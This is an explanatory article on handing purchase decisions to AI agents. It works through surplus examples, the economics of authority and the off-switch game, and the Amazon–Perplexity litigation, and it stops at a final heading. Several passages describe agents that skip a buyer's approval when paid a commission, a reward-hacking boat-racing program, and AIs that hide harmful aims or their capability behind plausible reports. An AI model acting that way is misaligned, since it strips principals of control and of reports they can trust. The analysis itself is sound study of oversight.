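# Delegating economic decisions to AI agents: who gains, and who keeps control

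## What it means to hand an economic decision to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone by taking actions, such as searching, bargaining or paying, without an instruction for each step. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Two other parties are usually involved: the agent provider, which builds or runs the agent, and the platform, which is the website or marketplace where the agent acts. Neither has quite the same interests as the principal. Delegating a purchase therefore raises the question of who gains financially, and the separate question of who really makes the decision.

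People have long left economic decisions to estate agents, brokers and headhunters, and software has long helped them shop. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents differ from earlier software in how much of a task they carry out. In their example, an economist who uses an academic search engine gets a list of articles, then has to refine the query and interpret the results. Google's Deep Research tool takes a written request, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and writes a report, with nobody overseeing the steps in between. The equivalent change in shopping is from a price-comparison site to software that reads the listings, writes to the sellers and pays one of them.

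People also instruct AI agents differently from earlier algorithms. Netflix's recommendation algorithm uses viewing choices to recommend programmes. It cannot recommend a bicycle, even if someone's viewing history hints at which one they would like. An agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, so people can ask it for almost anything, and can ask vaguely. Sellers can also use agents, for instance to deal with customers, in which case the seller is the principal.

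### Three levels of handing over

Someone who wants a bicycle for commuting could involve an AI agent at one of three levels. At the level of assistance, the AI recommends and the person chooses. The agent reads the listings and returns a shortlist with reasons, and the buyer picks one, writes to the seller and pays. At the level of approval, the AI chooses and the person can refuse. The agent settles on one bicycle, agrees a price, fills in the delivery address and stops at the payment page until the buyer accepts or declines. Under full delegation, the AI chooses and acts without sign-off. The buyer types "get me a commuter bicycle for no more than $250", and the agent buys one and then sends a receipt.

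*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the term "proxy consumer" both for an AI that recommends products and for one that buys them. Distinguishing the levels of delegation helps with questions of control, because they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An inattentive buyer ends up without a bicycle under assistance or approval, but under full delegation the agent buys one anyway, and it may be the wrong one.

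The level of delegation does not determine how much discretion the agent has. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes an early version of Amazon's Auto Buy feature. The shopper opens a product page, types a request such as "Buy these headphones for me when they're 30% off", and ticks a box to confirm. If the price falls that far, the order goes through, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before it ships. This is full delegation, since nobody approves the order when it is placed, but the shopper has already chosen the product and the price and left only the timing to the software. An agent that may pick any bicycle in the city has far more discretion, even if it must ask before it pays.

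One agent can also work at several levels at once. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, lets people limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It waits for approval before taking sensitive actions, but goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the person has already authorised.

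### Transaction costs and the two reasons to delegate

Besides the price, buying something involves what economists call transaction costs, the expense of using a market. These include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. For the bicycle, this means evenings spent on listings, messages to sellers who never reply, and perhaps a trip across town to look at a cracked frame. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs help to explain why firms exist, since a firm will do for itself what would be too expensive to arrange through the market. Much of the cost is human labour of a kind that, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, AI agents could do very cheaply.

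Demand for an AI agent derives from demand for what it obtains, since few people enjoy tasks such as compiling price lists. Shahidi and colleagues give two main reasons for using one. An agent may make a better decision than a person who lacks the information or patience to choose well. Or it may make a similar or slightly worse decision but save the person much of the effort. Someone who buys a home once a decade, and deals with professionals who trade homes every week, has most to gain from better decisions. For someone reordering paper towels, the benefit is almost entirely saved effort.

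Better decisions are harder to deliver than saved effort. When the payment company Visa tested several AI models as shopping assistants, in 42% of runs they failed to recommend a product that met the customer's needs, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Delegating can still save effort even if a fair number of the agent's choices are mediocre, provided that the person can easily spot the bad ones.

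Because an agent reduces the effort involved, people can also pursue some purchases, repairs and complaints that were once too much trouble. For example, an agent can watch prices for weeks or months and report only when one drops into the buyer's range, which hardly anyone would do by hand for a modest saving.

### Who gains: one bicycle, with numbers

Suppose a buyer would pay at most $300 for a bicycle that costs the seller $180. Any price in between leaves both better off, with $120 to share before other costs. Without an agent, the buyer pays $250 and spends $40 worth of time searching. With an agent, the buyer pays $230, and the agent's fee and the buyer's remaining effort come to $5.

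| | Unaided | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $250 | $230 |
| Search effort and fee | $40 | $5 |
| Buyer's gain | 300 − 250 − 40 = $10 | 300 − 230 − 5 = $65 |
| Seller's gain | 250 − 180 = $70 | 230 − 180 = $50 |
| Total | $80 | $115 |

Consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain from trade after subtracting the price and the cost of searching, rises from $10 to $65. Total surplus, which is what buyers and sellers gain together after all costs, rises from $80 to $115. Of the buyer's $55 gain, $35 is new surplus from avoiding the search. The other $20 comes from the price cut, which moves money from the seller to the buyer and doesn't change total surplus. A provider that advertises how much its agent saves people will naturally count the full $55.

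In the same example, the saved effort alone can make delegating worthwhile, even if the agent gets a worse price. If the agent paid $260, which is $10 more than the buyer would have paid unaided, the buyer would still come away with $35, compared with $10 from buying alone. The buyer would do better alone only if the agent paid more than $285.

The agent provider also affects how the gains are divided. The table treats the $5 as a real cost. If $4 of it were profit for the provider, total surplus would be $119, and the provider would be a third party sharing it. A buyer with no other agent to turn to would also accept much more than $5. At a price of $230, effort and fee together could reach $60 before the agent stopped being worthwhile. How much of the gain buyers keep therefore depends on competition among providers as well as on how good the agents are.

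Deadweight loss is total surplus that people could have had but did not. Suppose the buyer expects to pay $270. Searching unaided would leave the buyer $10 worse off (300 − 270 − 40), so the buyer does not search and there is no sale. With the agent, the trade would have gone ahead and produced $115 of surplus, $25 for the buyer and $90 for the seller. That $115 is deadweight loss if the agent is available but something keeps the buyer from using it. If no such agent exists, the $40 search is simply a cost of trading.

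An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision. Suppose the agent, to get its price of $230, asks fifty other sellers for a quote, and each spends a dollar's worth of time answering. The table leaves out that $50. Including it reduces total surplus with the agent from $115 to $65, which is less than the $80 without it. The buyer is still $55 ahead and will use the agent again. Shahidi and colleagues argue that adopting agents can be rational for each person and still lead to a poor outcome for the market as a whole. They say this is most likely under externalities, imperfect alignment and unequal information.

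### Who decides what the instruction left open

So far the agent has bought the right bicycle. Suppose instead that the buyer asked for "a commuter bicycle in good condition, under $250" and did not think to mention their height. The agent buys one for $230, but the frame is a size too small, so the bicycle is worth only $200 to this buyer. The price and the fee are the same as in the table, but the buyer is $35 worse off than if they had bought nothing, and total surplus falls to $15.

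This is misalignment, a difference between what the agent pursues and what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to writing contracts, since an instruction can't cover every feature of every product that might turn up, just as a contract can't cover every contingency. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two causes. People cannot state all their preferences fully or consistently, and the agent may misread the ones they do state. They expect the problem to grow with the number of things the person cares about. A house seller can brief an agent far more easily than a buyer can, because selling is mostly a matter of trading speed against price, while buying involves the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbours and dozens of other things.

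The provider's commercial interest is another possible source of misalignment. At Muse's launch, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios that the agent carried no advertising and that the company was exploring ways to earn revenue from it through commerce. A provider that earned more from some sales than from others would have a reason to build its agent to favor those sales.

An agent can fill some of the gaps by inferring what people want from what they have chosen before, an approach called revealed preference. Three earlier orders for medium frames are decent evidence of a customer's size. Past choices are weaker evidence about other things. Someone who bought the cheapest bicycle as a student may have been short of money and not have liked cheap bicycles.

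Suppose the seller offers the same bicycle with a lock and lights for $245, and the instruction neither asked for these extras nor ruled them out. Someone has to decide whether to accept. The right to decide whatever a contract or instruction left open is called a residual control right. Under approval, the buyer keeps this right, because the agent must ask the buyer to accept or reject the changed order. Under full delegation, it passes to the agent, and in practice much of it passes to the agent provider, whose engineers decided how the software behaves when the instructions don't cover a case. Hadfield and Koh treat how agents fill such gaps, and when they should stop and defer to a person, as a design choice that someone has to make.

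Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is actual power over it and tends to go to whoever has the information. A buyer looking at an approval screen has formal authority over the purchase. But if the agent has read sixty listings and the buyer has seen one, the buyer has little basis for refusing, and refusing means starting again. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) notes that the correct price for the wrong shoe size makes a plausible total, so a glance at the sum will not catch the mistake. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, in which case they keep their formal authority but lose most of their real authority. The opposite can happen under full delegation. The Auto Buy shopper who names the product and the price approves nothing at the moment of purchase, but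 has already made nearly all of the decision.

The holder of a right to refuse can also use it to do harm. Suppose the agent and a seller agree on $230, subject to the buyer's approval, and the seller spends $30 on fitting a child seat that no other customer would want. The buyer now threatens to refuse unless the price drops to $205. The seller cannot recover the $30, and would lose $5 by giving in but $30 by keeping the bicycle. This is called hold-up, in which one party uses a veto to take a larger share after another has made an investment it cannot recover. A seller who expects this will not fit the seat, even if the buyer would gladly have paid for it.

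### What people can use in late 2026

Several of the main consumer agents need the user's approval before they buy anything. Meta's Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, according to Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, and it reached the UK later that month. It keeps comparing products after the user closes the app, but it must ask again before every purchase, including at shops the user has already linked and with a card already on file. On 13 November OpenAI began offering US subscribers on its ChatGPT Pro plan a payment tool that they use through personal agents named dots. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Google's checkout agent waits for a target price, shows the order for review and buys when the shopper taps a button. Amazon goes further. Its assistant, Alexa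 for Shopping, answers questions and compares products, and Amazon (2026) still listed auto-buy among its features in mid-November. Some retailers, including Amazon, block other companies' agents.

AI providers plan for users to delegate more decisions to agents. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects its users to delegate more over time. Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, launched in May 2026 without the ability to buy on its own, but VentureBeat's *Google's new AI agent can draft your emails* describes a payment protocol that Google built to allow this. The user names acceptable brands, products and spending limits, and the agent completes any purchase that fits them.

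## Theory: should the person or the machine have the final say?

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which is about firms rather than machines. A head office and a division manager can carry out one project or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing at random. Each can put effort into investigating, which gives head office a probability E, and the manager a probability e, of learning what every project is worth. They may prefer different projects, though each side's favourite is worth something to the other.

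In this model, if head office has formal authority and knows the projects, it picks its own favourite. If it knows nothing about them, it is sensible to approve whatever the manager proposes, because the proposal is worth something and a random pick is not. The bicycle buyer at the approval screen is in much the same position.

When head office keeps formal authority, the manager investigates less. His findings matter only when head office has learned nothing, so the better informed head office is, the less reason he has to look. Giving him formal authority restores his initiative, but he will then sometimes carry out a project that head office would have rejected. Aghion and Tirole conclude that head office should keep the decisions it already understands well, where the manager's initiative adds little. They also describe contingent delegation, a compromise in which the manager acts without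 approval and head office can stop the project later at a high cost. Amazon's 24-hour cancellation window is a similar arrangement, but cancelling costs little.

An AI agent does not put in less effort because a person may overrule it, so the argument from initiative gives little reason to hand it authority. The argument from information still applies. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating to a better-informed agent is better than asking for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

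For example, suppose the right amount to spend on repairing a bicycle is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the agent knows the figure but the owner does not. The agent is built to prefer spending $10 more than the right amount, so if the owner delegates the decision, it overspends by $10 every time. If the agent only advises, the owner will discount any precise figure as inflated, and the most the agent can credibly convey is whether the right amount is below or above $30. The owner then spends $15 or $65 and misses by $14.50 on average, so delegating is better. But if the agent prefers to overspend by $30, delegating is worse. None of its advice is credible, yet an owner who always spends $50 misses by $25 on average, compared with $30 under delegation.

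Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects refusals has a reason to propose what the principal will accept, so the principal loses some of the agent's information. This is an argument against the approval level of delegation, at least for agents that adjust their proposals in this way.

Payments between the principal and the agent can also change who decides. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, communication, and internal markets*, let the agent charge for its services or pay the principal. The two sides then allocate authority to maximise their combined payoff, which can lead a principal who would otherwise have kept authority to delegate.

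### Adding an AI to the firm

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a firm whose head office uses an AI to investigate. The firm must decide whether the AI or a human employee has the final say. In this version, the employee's effort depends on who has authority.

The firm's favourite project is worth B to the firm and βb to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth αB to the firm and b to the employee. The congruence parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much each side gets from the other's favourite. A neutral project is worth nothing to either side, and some other projects are so bad that neither side would risk choosing one without knowing what it was worth.

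The AI costs nothing to run and learns every project's value with probability E, which measures its capability. The employee learns the values with probability e, and the effort required, g(e), rises ever more steeply with e. The firm first assigns authority, and the employee then chooses how hard to work. The side without authority reports what it knows, and the side with authority picks a project. If only one side has learned the values, its preferred project goes ahead, so authority matters only when both have learned them.

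| Who has authority | Firm's expected payoff | Employee's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| Employee | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |

The employee works until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for the cost of that last bit of effort, the two conditions are:

- AI authority: (1 − E)b = g′(e)
- Employee authority: (1 − βE)b = g′(e)

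When the AI decides, the employee's findings matter only in the share 1 − E of cases where the AI has learned nothing. When the employee decides, the findings always matter, but they add less than b because the employee could fall back on the AI's suggestion, which is worth βb. Since β is at most 1, the employee never works harder under AI authority. In both cases, the employee puts in less effort as the AI becomes more capable, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

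The effect can be large enough to make having an AI worse than having none. For example, if B = 100, b = 1, α = β = 0.8 and the cost of effort is e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, effort is 1 − E when the AI decides and 1 − 0.8E when the employee does.

| AI capability E | Effort, AI decides | Firm's payoff, AI decides | Effort, employee decides | Firm's payoff, employee decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
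| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.6 | 68 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 80 | 0.4 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90.8 | 0.28 | 87.2 |

With no AI, the employee always finds a project worth 80 to the firm. An AI that works half the time would raise the firm's payoff to 90 if the employee kept working as before (50 from the AI, plus half of 80). But the employee halves their effort, so the firm gets only 70. The employee is slightly better off, getting 0.525 after effort costs instead of 0.5. The firm breaks even only when the AI works 75% of the time (E = 0.75) under AI authority, or 80% of the time (E = 0.8) under employee authority.

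In this example the firm always gets 4E more when the AI has authority than when the employee does, but other numbers reverse that. Let α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and b = 0.5. The employee now has aims close to the firm's, dislikes the AI's choices, and working alone would learn the projects' values only half the time. Without AI the firm gets 45. With an AI at E = 0.5 it gets 61.25 if the AI decides and 67 if the employee does. Employee authority remains better for the firm until E reaches about 0.88. In this theory, who should have the final say therefore depends on whose aims fit the firm's, how good the AI is, and how strongly the employee's effort responds to it.

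Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from these conditions. A replacement AI is so reliable that it should make the decision, and the firm wants to improve it further. An augmentation AI is weaker and leaves the decision to a well-aligned employee whose effort hardly changes, so the firm also benefits from improving this type. An unreliable AI makes the decision because the employee's aims are far from the firm's, but the firm keeps its quality below what is technically possible so that the employee keeps working. With an antagonistic AI, the employee decides, and the firm biases the AI towards projects the employee dislikes to give the employee a reason to find something better.

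The last two are strange things to build, and they look more attractive in the model than they are because it leaves out bonuses. A firm that could pay for effort would have less need to spoil its AI, but paying for effort gets expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes workers who can check an AI's output or submit it untouched, and cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of sustaining effort can grow rapidly as the AI gets more accurate. For example, a worker might receive a bonus only for correct output and be able to catch every error by putting $1 worth of effort into checking. The bonus must then be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile when the AI errs 10% of the time, and at least $100 when it errs 1% of the time.

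People can also stop checking the AI's answers when they have no boss and make every decision themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or works the problem out. This person may rationally accept the answer even when their own would be more accurate. If a right answer earns $10, a wrong one loses $10 and thinking costs $3, someone who would be right 90% of the time after thinking does better to accept advice that is right 80% of the time. Anyone else who depends on the decision being right would prefer that this person work the problem out.

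Even a diligent person can make poor use of an AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the benefit of AI assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. The person and the AI often draw on the same sources, so a buyer who has read the reviews and then hears a recommendation based on them may count the evidence twice. If the penalty is large enough, the AI alone does better than the person with the AI.

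### Instructions as incomplete contracts

In Athey and colleagues' main model, the AI picks exactly what the firm wants whenever it learns the projects' values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why a real AI will not. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every possible situation. People don't write such contracts because they cannot foresee everything, drafting costs more than it is worth, courts could not verify some of the terms, and sometimes they expect to renegotiate once they know more.

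Each reason has a counterpart in AI design. Designers overlook cases, run out of engineering time, want things that no known training method can teach, or plan to revise the objective later. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

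Human contracts work despite being incomplete because law and custom fill the gaps. A mover hired to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Language models pick up many such conventions from text, but *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that their contracts are incomplete too, since nobody can define the right reward for every input and output.

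More detailed instructions can make things worse if they cover only what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from research on pay, where the usual example is a teacher who earns more for higher test scores and so neglects what the test leaves out. For an agent shopping for a bicycle, the money saved is easier to measure than how well the frame fits the buyer. A provider that trained its agent hard on savings might get one that finds cheap bicycles of the wrong size. A weaker reward for savings could serve buyers better.

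Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic rule that the right to make decisions the contract doesn't cover (the residual control right) should go to the party whose decisions of this kind affect the joint gain more. The rule favours giving the final say to the agent when buying paper towels and to the person when buying a house. But the person may be unable to take control of everything. Park's *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to an AI whose provider has already set its limits. Users can change their prompts and workflows, but not the training that fixed which recommendations the AI will make.

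Park tested this with 20 business scenarios, each with two options, on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic and on Meta's Llama before and after the training that instils its provider's values. After that training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. The commercial models were at least comparably rigid, although outsiders can't compare them with the versions from before this training. A manager who signs off on such recommendations has formal authority, but only over options that another company has narrowed.

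### An agent that gains by asking

If instructions will always have gaps, it would help if the agent let people correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would accept correction without being forced. In their model, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow or stop it. The action is worth U to the person, and stopping is worth zero. The agent pursues the person's payoff but doesn't know U.

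A person who never errs allows the action only when U is positive, so asking has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], where E[·] denotes the expected value. The better of acting without asking and switching off has an expected value of max(E[U], 0). Asking is never worse than this, and it is better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The bicycle from the previous section leaves the buyer $65 better off if the frame fits and $35 worse off if it is too small. If an agent is 80% sure of the fit, the expected gain from buying at once is 0.8 × 65 − 0.2 × 35 = $45. If the agent asks first, the buyer turns down a frame that is too small, and the expected gain rises to 0.8 × 65 = $52. The buyer's right to refuse adds $7 to the expected gain, so an agent whose only goal is to maximize that gain has no reason to bypass the buyer.

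That changes if the buyer makes mistakes. If the buyer wrongly refuses good frames and wrongly accepts bad ones with the same probability r, asking is worth 52 − 59r, which falls below $45 once r exceeds about 12%. For an agent that is 95% sure of the fit, the limit is about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

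gain from asking = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and its slope, π′(U), measures how well the person's decisions track what the action is worth. C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The case for asking the person is stronger when the agent is uncertain and when the person has good judgement. The paper's example of the opposite extreme is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

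Designers cannot just make the agent very unsure of what the person wants. An agent with no information about the person's preferences cannot make sensible proposals, and the loss grows with the number of options, which matters for software choosing among thousands of listings. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance uncertainty against usefulness. The game also does not count the value of the buyer's time. If answering took $10 worth of the buyer's time, the $7 gained by asking would not justify it. Later sections cover rules for when an agent should ask.

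The argument depends on the agent pursuing the buyer's payoff. Suppose its provider has built it to count a $40 commission as well. A frame that is too small now counts as a gain of $5, and the agent's expected payoff is 45 + 40 = $85 from buying at once but only 0.8 × (65 + 40) = $84 from asking, so it does better by not asking. This helps to reconcile the game with Dessein's result on vetoes. A veto is useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't and the agent shares the person's goal, but it is much less useful when the agent has both the information and a goal of its own.

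### Delegating everything, or one kind of decision

How well aligned must an agent be to justify full delegation, which removes that check? *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes universal delegation, which covers any decision, from context-specific delegation, which covers a chosen class of decisions.

Under their strict definitions, a principal "values" an agent if, for every decision problem (a set of options), the principal expects at least as much from the agent's choice as from any option in the set. A principal "totally trusts" an agent if, for any quantity and any threshold, learning that the agent expects the quantity to reach the threshold leads the principal to expect so too. Dorst and others proved earlier that valuing and total trust are equivalent when the principal and agent have the same goals.

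Herrmann and colleagues then let the goals differ, and suppose that the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. They show that delegating every decision still requires near-perfect alignment. Given a rich enough range of possible actions, the principal wants to do so only if, whenever the principal would then prefer one action to another, the agent prefers it too. If the two disagree about even a single pair of actions, some decision problem offers just that pair, and the principal loses by delegating it.

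Restricting the class of decisions removes many of the awkward cases. In one example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. The agent will forecast a 60% or 40% chance of rain. The principal thinks the agent is far too cautious, believing that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. At a price of 50 cents, the principal expects to gain nothing by deciding alone but 25 cents on average by delegating, because the agent would buy only when rain is coming. At 90 cents, the agent refuses to buy even when it forecasts 60%, though a principal who had seen that forecast would want to buy. But without the forecast, the principal would not buy at 90 cents either. In this example, delegating is never worse than deciding alone at any price.

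An agent may also have access to opportunities that the principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice faces one of three boxes at random and Bob one of five. Each can choose whether to open the box. Alice's boxes are worth 0.67 on average and Bob's are worth 1.90, so Alice should delegate even if Bob keeps 1 as a fee. Wider reach can also make delegation worse, since the agent may run into worse problems than the principal would ever have faced.

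Meta's Muse allows context-specific delegation by letting people limit permissions to one task or service. But delegating only a narrow class of decisions does not guarantee good choices. For example, "commuter bicycles under $250" sounds narrow but includes frames of the wrong size. The principal needs a fair idea of which cases will come up and how the agent will handle them.

### Relaxing the assumptions

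Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows the AI's capability, but people rarely do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that either helps its designer or tries to do harm. The designer can't tell which, and a harmful AI keeps its reports plausible to avoid detection. The paper studies how to limit the damage through the information and discretion the AI gets. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats both capability and alignment as hidden, so an AI may conceal what it can do. If more capable AIs are also less biased, the designer can do as well as someone who knew both qualities and set the terms for each AI separately. A provider's commercial interests could undermine that condition.

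Most of these models also cover a single decision, whereas people can change how much they delegate as they learn. In Dixon's (2026) *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, an organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of a process it has already validated. If the AI suggests putting 60% of a fund in shares, the existing process suggests 40% and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund puts 45% in shares. The weight changes with evidence of the AI's reliability, which does not include the AI's own stated confidence. In simulations, this adaptive rule beat five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a rule that moved straight back towards the existing process did better when the AI was persistently poor. The simulations scored every rule on the objective that the adaptive rule was designed to maximise, which favoured it.

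*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates control passing between an AI and a person, with a cost for human control and for each switch. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 reduced the time people spent in charge and increased the number of incidents. Quadrupling the cost of each switch cut the average number of switches from 1.9 to 0.7 in runs that began with the person in charge, and from 1.3 to 0.9 in runs that began with the AI. The initial choice of who decides is therefore likely to last longer when switching costs more.

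Repeated delegation can also discipline the agent. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) separates what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do, and points out that its conduct can change its later permissions. An agent whose objective gives weight to later tasks then has a reason to behave well now. Learning by trial works better for buying paper towels than for buying houses, because a buyer who moves once a decade gets very few trials.

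None of the models described here accounts for how the market might respond. In Athey and colleagues' model, a project is worth B to the firm however many competitors use the same AI to find it. The bicycle costs $230 whether one buyer sends an agent or all of them do. But if sellers learn that many agents will accept any suitable bicycle under $250, they have a reason to ask $249. A buyer's best choice between approval and full delegation then depends on what other buyers have chosen.

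## Theory and disputes: may a user send an agent into an account?

The models discussed so far divide authority between a principal and an agent. But an agent that shops online often works inside the principal's account on a platform, and the platform may object. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about whether a platform can keep such an agent out. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on AI agents and hacking law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

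### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon for a customer who has logged in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests Amazon's pages as any other browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed with the court.

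Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity tool allegedly placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Amazon detected Comet in its store in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier on 19 August. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the barrier. Amazon sued in November 2025.

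Amazon argued that Perplexity was trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025) and that Comet deliberately failed to identify itself as an agent. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. It told the appeals court that an agent shopping for someone does nothing different from a person using a browser, and compared the assistant to Apple's Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself likens the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

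A district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and temporarily barred Comet's assistant from buying on Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. The main law at issue, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

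In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. But in Perplexity's case, the judges thought the technology was different enough that the earlier ruling did not settle the matter. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

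The ruling covers only what "access" means in these laws, on the facts then before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, the court adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider might become the legally responsible party if it does enough of the work, though nobody has yet defined how much is enough.

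Amazon has since turned to those terms. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. The new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It matters where requests to Amazon come from, because the August ruling assumes they come from the customer's own machine.

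Perplexity's victory means that Amazon probably can't use hacking law against this particular design, but it does not give customers a right to send an agent into their accounts. Amazon may still block the agent by technical means, and a customer who agreed to Amazon's terms may be breaking them by using it.

### Which shops let agents in

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violates terms "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin lists Amazon's objections: Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' log-in details, and ignores the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta had said at launch that passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

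The Perplexity ruling may not protect Muse. Muse keeps comparing products after the user closes the app, so some of it presumably runs on Meta's machines rather than the user's. A court could then find that Meta itself is accessing Amazon.

Other blocks are older. In November 2025 Amazon changed the file that lists which of its pages automated visitors may read, shutting out OpenAI's new shopping tool, according to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*. eBay has also moved to stop independent agents from completing purchases, and MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents* describes similar measures at Shopify, which hosts online shops for other businesses. The Information reports that many sites treated the first browser agents as bots and turned them away.

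Some shops prefer to admit agents by agreement. Target arranged for people to buy its products through Google's Gemini assistant, though Glossy's *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns* notes that Target warned consumers about such purchases. In November 2026 shops were still divided over whether to accept agents, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

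Amazon also has its own agent feature, Buy for Me, which completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon customers. Some retailers told The Information that they suspect Amazon of collecting their listings automatically, sometimes with out-of-date results. Amazon can answer that it lets retailers opt out, as it asked Meta to let Amazon do. It compares the situation to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

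Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse. It has a large advertising business because many shoppers start their searches on its site, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that shoppers could start with agents instead. A block on agents may therefore protect customers' passwords, Amazon's advertising income or both, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

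### A model with three parties

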